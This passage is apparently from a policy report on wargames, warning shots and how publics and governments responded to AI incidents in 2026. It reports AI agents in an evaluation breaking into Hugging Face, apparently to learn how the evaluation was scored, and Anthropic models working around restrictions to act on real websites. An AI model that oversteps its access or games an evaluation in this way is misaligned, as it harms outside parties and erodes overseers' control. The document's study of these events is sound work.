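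In two of the four sessions, players also discussed how the public would react, and in the first round they concentrated on preventing panic. This shows that some officials and analysts still expect panic, as their predecessors did in the 1930s. It is not evidence that the public would panic, because the players were not facing a real attack.

A second scenario, Two Moonshots, is closer to the argument about a decisive lead. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six sessions of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had built it and asked for government support. Players who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, and took more seriously options that could destabilise relations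 with China. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Root (2026) uses a game-theory model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and reaches a compatible result, that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

Researchers have since extended the exercises to other crises and countries. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants on a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had groups of 15 to 20 senior officials play cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

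The two scenarios about China are most useful for showing which beliefs change officials' advice. They are much weaker evidence of what governments would do. All the players represented the American government, so the sessions cannot test whether China would sabotage a project or give in to a threat. The players also did not have to answer to voters or live with the consequences.

Games played by AI models are even weaker evidence. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) discusses an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in which three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Real governments have been through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, so the models are a poor stand-in for them.

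### When a comparison with bombing is sound

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often reject the comparison because AI is general-purpose software, private companies build most of it, and it changes quickly and is hard to inspect. Also, no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that how much these differences matter depends on what the comparison is for. Copying a policy requires the two cases to be closely alike, while borrowing a concept such as deterrence, or learning from a past mistake, requires only limited similarity. The British airmen who used colonial policing as a guide to bombing Germany assumed the two were far more alike than they were.

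As with copying a policy, planners can use the bombing of cities to predict how people will respond to AI only if the two situations are alike in whatever caused people's behaviour. They differ in at least three ways that could matter.

**Visible and invisible harm.** A bombed family and its neighbours could see what had happened to its house. An AI attack that cut off heating in winter would also be visible, so evidence from Britain and Ukraine is relevant. A rival's growing lead in AI would do no immediate harm that ordinary people could see. They would learn of the lead from officials, companies and the press, and might not believe them. The public might not react until a government announced a threat or made a concession.

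Londoners knew that Germany was bombing them, so they knew whom to be angry at. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-assisted cyberattacks may be harder to trace, and in the Robot Insurgency sessions, uncertainty about the attacker left players torn between incompatible responses. If people don't know who attacked them, they may rally less strongly behind their government, or they may quarrel about who is to blame. This matters less for coercion than for sabotage and accidents, because a state that wants a concession must eventually tell the other government what it wants.

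Britain had years to plan its shelters and evacuation, and the warring governments of 1914–18 had years to develop rationing and war finance. A fast-moving AI crisis might allow only days, so the endurance of those states is a poor guide to how well a government would cope. The absence of mass panic is a better guide, because people did not panic en masse even at the start of the war, before they had time to adapt.

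## How publics and governments have responded to AI incidents

Forecasts of how the world would react to AI incidents are easier to check than forecasts about coercion between states, because incidents have occurred repeatedly since July 2026. Many researchers and campaigners expected a warning shot, meaning an incident short of catastrophe, to shock governments into regulating AI. Others expected little reaction, because they thought people would get used to each new failure or blame it on something other than AI.

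### What a warning shot would have to do

The worst harms that people predict from AI are abstract, and some sound like science fiction. The main reason to expect a visible accident to change policy is that it might make these harms concrete. But the political scientist John Kingdon argued that an alarming problem changes policy only if someone has a workable solution ready and the politics are favourable at the same moment. He called such moments policy windows, and they tend to be brief.

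The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a window for government action without an accident. The chatbot reached 100 million users in two months. Several governments then set up institutes to test AI for safety, and European legislators amended their draft AI Act. But an international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only a non-binding declaration.

Some advocates of halting work on superintelligence doubt that any incident will be enough. They argue that a successful warning shot would have to meet six conditions:

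- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** people feel its effects or can easily picture them.
- **Sudden:** the harm comes quickly enough for everyone to notice it at once.
- **Unexpected:** it goes beyond what people already thought possible, so they have a reason to change their minds.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
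- **Producing backlash:** it turns people against further AI development, and does not simply persuade them to buy more AI for protection.

A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would frighten people, but they might never learn that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. Governments would also want AI to help find vaccines, so the pandemic could increase spending on AI.

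The most likely response to a cyberattack on infrastructure is to buy AI for defence. Technical damage doesn't reliably predict how people will react. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown made a deep impression on Americans, although the criminals never reached the pipeline's controls. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security field remember it.

Military robots show how people can get used to change. Security forces were using drones to drop tear gas in 2018, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines. Each step caused some local outrage or made the defence news, but none produced a lasting response. Armies that lose fewer soldiers by sending robots will want more of them.

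The probabilities of the six conditions multiply, as they do for Douhet's assumptions about bombing. If an incident has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each condition, it has about a 12 per cent chance of meeting all six. But there may be many incidents, and with ten independent ones, the chance that at least one meets all six is about 71 per cent. In practice the incidents would not be independent, because each makes the next less surprising, and people who were indifferent to the first nine may well be indifferent to the tenth.

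These advocates also set a high bar for success, since they want governments to stop the most advanced AI development. A law requiring companies to report incidents would count for little by that standard, even though it would bear out a forecast of "more regulation."

One reply is that leaders may act without a disaster. With most technologies, politicians could wait for an accident because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else, so once they understood the danger they might treat it like a threat of war. Governments recognised the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by building the bomb, and the Baruch Plan for international control failed. Sceptics also object that vivid events tend to change people's minds much more often than arguments about the future do.

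A survey taken just before the incidents of 2026 gave some support to those who expected the public to react little. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed from 29 May to 3 June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI that highly. These figures are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made little difference to people's political priorities. The title's "don't care" is too strong, though, since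 someone can worry about AI and still put prices and health care first.

### The record since July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

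OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems during these months. The main responses by companies and governments can be put in a rough order, although some had little to do with any incident.

| Date | Response | Did an incident prompt it? |
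|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts yearly audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028 | Almost certainly not |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Probably |
| Summer to October | The Federal Trade Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic | At least partly |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Yes, a research model had gained limited internet access |
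| 4 October | President Trump announces an AI task force | Unclear |
| 9 October | Anthropic reports that it has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations | Yes, its models had acted on real websites |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No, according to its chief executive |
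| 1 January 2027 | New York's incident-reporting law takes effect | No, it dates from 2025 |

Companies acted first. Axios reported OpenAI's August pause that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a longer pause in September. By November, OpenAI's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic described its own problems in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its models had acted on websites that included some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

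Anthropic's training delay in November was different. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it, and he had already called for a slower pace in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he also said that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

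California's lawsuit is the clearest official reaction to the break-in. The Los Angeles Times reported in November, in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began its inquiry in the summer. The commission reportedly asked for documents on privacy policies as well as safety incidents, so officials may have had other reasons to open the inquiry. Axios reported in October, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the commission was using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not have to wait for a new AI law, and neither did California.

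The state AI laws were already under way. California had required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July, when the law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Legislators had already passed the bill by then, so the break-in can hardly have been the cause. Counting every AI law after July as a response would therefore exaggerate the effect of the incidents. But earlier laws can still affect what happens after future incidents. New York's will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which should give officials better evidence.

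President Trump's statements on AI risk and regulation shifted back and forth. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"...*). Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Three weeks later he put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"...*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

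The incidents may have contributed to this change of tone, but any of three other developments could have moved the president without them. One was the midterm elections. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats had "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation. AI systems also became much more capable that autumn, and industry leaders were themselves calling for a slower pace.

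By early December, the response fell between the forecasts of sweeping regulation and of indifference. OpenAI had stopped some of its most valuable work twice, and a large state had taken it to court. But the federal government had not adopted the slowdown that Amodei and others wanted, and the president still opposed strict rules. Less than five months had passed, too little time to rule out a later law.

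### Why most polls cannot show a reaction

Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

| Dates of interviews | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| 16–18 September | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 55% stop or slow down |
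| 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% stop or slow down |
| 24–28 September | AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
| 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% too quickly |

The lowest and highest results come from polls that finished nine days apart. It is very unlikely that more than a fifth of Americans changed their minds in between, so the wording is a better explanation for the gap. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a reason to stop or slow down, the need to evaluate safety. In that poll, 77 per cent chose one of those two options and 14 per cent chose the current pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) included no such reason, and 55 per cent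 chose to stop or slow down while 37 per cent chose the current pace. The share who wanted companies to stop altogether was 30 per cent in the first poll and 12 per cent in the second.

The other three polls measured opinions about how fast AI was moving, not opinions about what companies should do about it. Someone may think AI is moving too fast and still not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones continue.

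Small changes to a poll question can create a false trend. In a poll of 9–11 May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. These figures add up to 100, so people apparently could not answer "don't know". Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) reported that only 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, but 12 per cent did not know. Among those who gave an opinion, the share was 74 per cent, slightly higher than in the first poll.

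The same problem makes it hard to tell from polls before and after the summer whether the incidents changed public opinion. The 65 per cent figure came from a poll of 1,604 adult citizens between 29 May and 1 June (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). In October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked almost the same question and got 71 per cent, but this time the sample was 1,381 registered voters, who may follow the news more closely, and only 7 per cent of them did not know. Without the don't-knows, the share rises from 74 to 76 per cent, which is well within the margin of error.

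The two parties' supporters, however, seem to have moved apart. In the June poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In October the figures were 82 and 59 per cent, so the gap had grown from 5 points to 23. The June poll sampled citizens and the October poll sampled voters, but that change is unlikely to have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Trump's rejection of a slowdown and the Democrats' use of it in their campaign are more likely explanations. The split also began earlier. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. As with Russian opinion on the war, the national average hides this split.

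### One question asked before and after July

Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In a poll published on 30 March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 55 per cent expected more harm and 34 per cent more good. In late September, after the break-in and several other incidents, the figures were 53 and 34 per cent.

The September poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the March poll had a similar one, a difference of less than about 5 points between them could plausibly be due to chance. The incidents could therefore have caused a shift of a few points, too small for the polls to detect, but they do not seem to have caused a large one. Opinion had changed much more in the previous year. In a Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) from April 2025, 44 per cent expected more harm than good and 38 per cent expected the reverse.

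This question may be a poor test of how people reacted to rogue agents, because worry about jobs, schools or fake videos could easily outweigh worry about a break-in at a company that most people have never used. Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents acting on their own. Humans using AI were the greater worry for 52 per cent, and agents for 33 per cent. There is no earlier figure, so the 33 per cent could be a rise, a fall or no change.

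Other evidence suggests that concern was growing in the late summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18–21 September. But concern has also risen without a comparable incident. Between March and June 2025, the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 to 43 per cent (YouGov 2025). Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, and Semafor was already reporting this in July. To attribute a later rise to the incidents, a researcher would have to show that concern grew faster after them than before.

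Pew Research Center's next annual survey, in 2027, may provide a better test. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. In its latest survey, from 22–28 June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, and the figure has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023. Because earlier results were so stable and the latest interviews finished just before July, a jump in the next survey would stand out. However, it would reflect other events between the two surveys as well as the incidents.

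Americans already agreed on many of the principles. In February, 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent thought it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). After the incidents, Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Politicians can ignore a view that most voters hold if few of them vote on it. It would therefore be more useful to track the share of voters who rank AI among their top issues, which was 6 per cent in Jain's survey, than to measure again whether people think AI is moving too fast.

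### When disasters led to international agreements

Earlier disasters provide a rough reference class for what governments do after a shock. They have produced very different results.

| Event | Circumstances | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Very little radiation escaped, and the harm stayed inside the United States | No new treaty |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | A United Nations body had prepared the ground, and industry had substitutes for the chemicals responsible | The Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, in 1987 |
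| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Fallout crossed borders, and a trusted international agency already existed | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | It had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | Governments disputed its origin, and the United States and China were rivals | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

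Five conditions seem to have helped: the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, a capable international body already existed, someone had a solution ready, and the major governments had reasons to cooperate. Chernobyl met most of them. Swedish workers detected the radiation two days after the explosion, so the Soviet Union could not hide the accident for long. The International Atomic Energy Agency had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

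The ozone treaty was a slower response than it looks. Scientists had proposed the underlying theory in 1974, and governments already had a draft framework to build on by the time the discovery of the ozone hole caused alarm. Chemical companies resisted regulation for ten years, then changed sides after the American firm DuPont had developed profitable alternatives.

Some effects of an incident may also appear only after the next one. About 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island as officials made conflicting statements. The American nuclear industry then created an institute whose experts inspected one another's plants. Other countries did not copy it at first, but after Chernobyl, the world's nuclear operators founded a similar international association.

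These five events cannot prove that the five conditions are the right ones, because five conditions that may each be present or absent give 32 combinations. People also chose the conditions after they knew the results. Fukushima does not fit well, since its cause was clear and the same agency was there to help, yet no new treaty followed, possibly because governments had already agreed on the most obvious measures after Chernobyl. The list also includes only famous events, so it omits accidents that alarmed specialists and were then forgotten.

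The Hugging Face break-in had an unusually clear cause, because OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. It largely failed to meet the other conditions, since nobody died, no AI body has the standing of the atomic energy agency, and the leading AI powers distrust each other. Three Mile Island is probably the closest match, because it did little physical harm but provoked a strong domestic reaction and changed industry practice. But it is easy to choose a matching disaster after seeing the response. The comparison would be more convincing if someone used it to predict a response in advance, for example that no binding AI treaty will follow until an incident does serious harm in several countries.

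After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Three Mile Island led to no such arrangement with the Soviet Union. It is uncertain whether the summer's incidents led to the dialogue, since the two governments had many other reasons to talk.

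### Scoring a forecast of government restrictions

Most predictions about warning shots are too vague to score, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts with dates and probabilities. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked a panel of AI experts and a group of forecasters with strong records when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034.

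Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also noted that the EU would gain new powers under its AI Act in August 2026. Others expected companies' restraint to make government action unnecessary, and thought governments would usually regulate how people use a model after its release.

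The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that this would happen by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of 15 per cent by 2031, far below the 50 per cent chance of a government restriction by 2030. A smaller incident might be enough to prompt a restriction, but many of the experts evidently thought governments could act before a major disaster, as critics of the warning-shot theory argue.

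On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the question covered only restrictions on a model's first release, and Anthropic had already released both. The break-in at Hugging Face cannot have caused the order because it happened later. The suspension seems not to have excluded every foreign user for long, since Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July, according to its October report *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

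None of the government responses to the later incidents stopped a model's first release. Anthropic decided on its own to hold back new frontier models, and other companies kept releasing theirs. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google released the model on 18 November, its fourth in seven weeks. In early December, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research rather than a model release, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*.

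Six months without a restriction hardly test the forecast. If the risk of a restriction is steady and the median expert is right about 2028, the chance of one between the survey and early December was only about 5 per cent. A forecaster who thought restrictions almost impossible would also have expected none in that period.

The near miss in June is slightly more informative, but its implications depend on why it happened. Suppose we think the true chance of a restriction by 2030 is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent. If an order like the one in June is twice as likely in the first case, seeing it should raise our confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 67 per cent. But if governments see limits on access as a substitute for blocking releases, the order could instead be a reason to favour the lower figure, and we can't tell from one event which interpretation is right.

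The order does show that the US government was able and willing to limit access to a frontier model at short notice. It also shows how much a forecast's score can depend on how the question is defined. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked about any government restriction on access to a frontier model, the answer would have been yes within two days of the survey's close.
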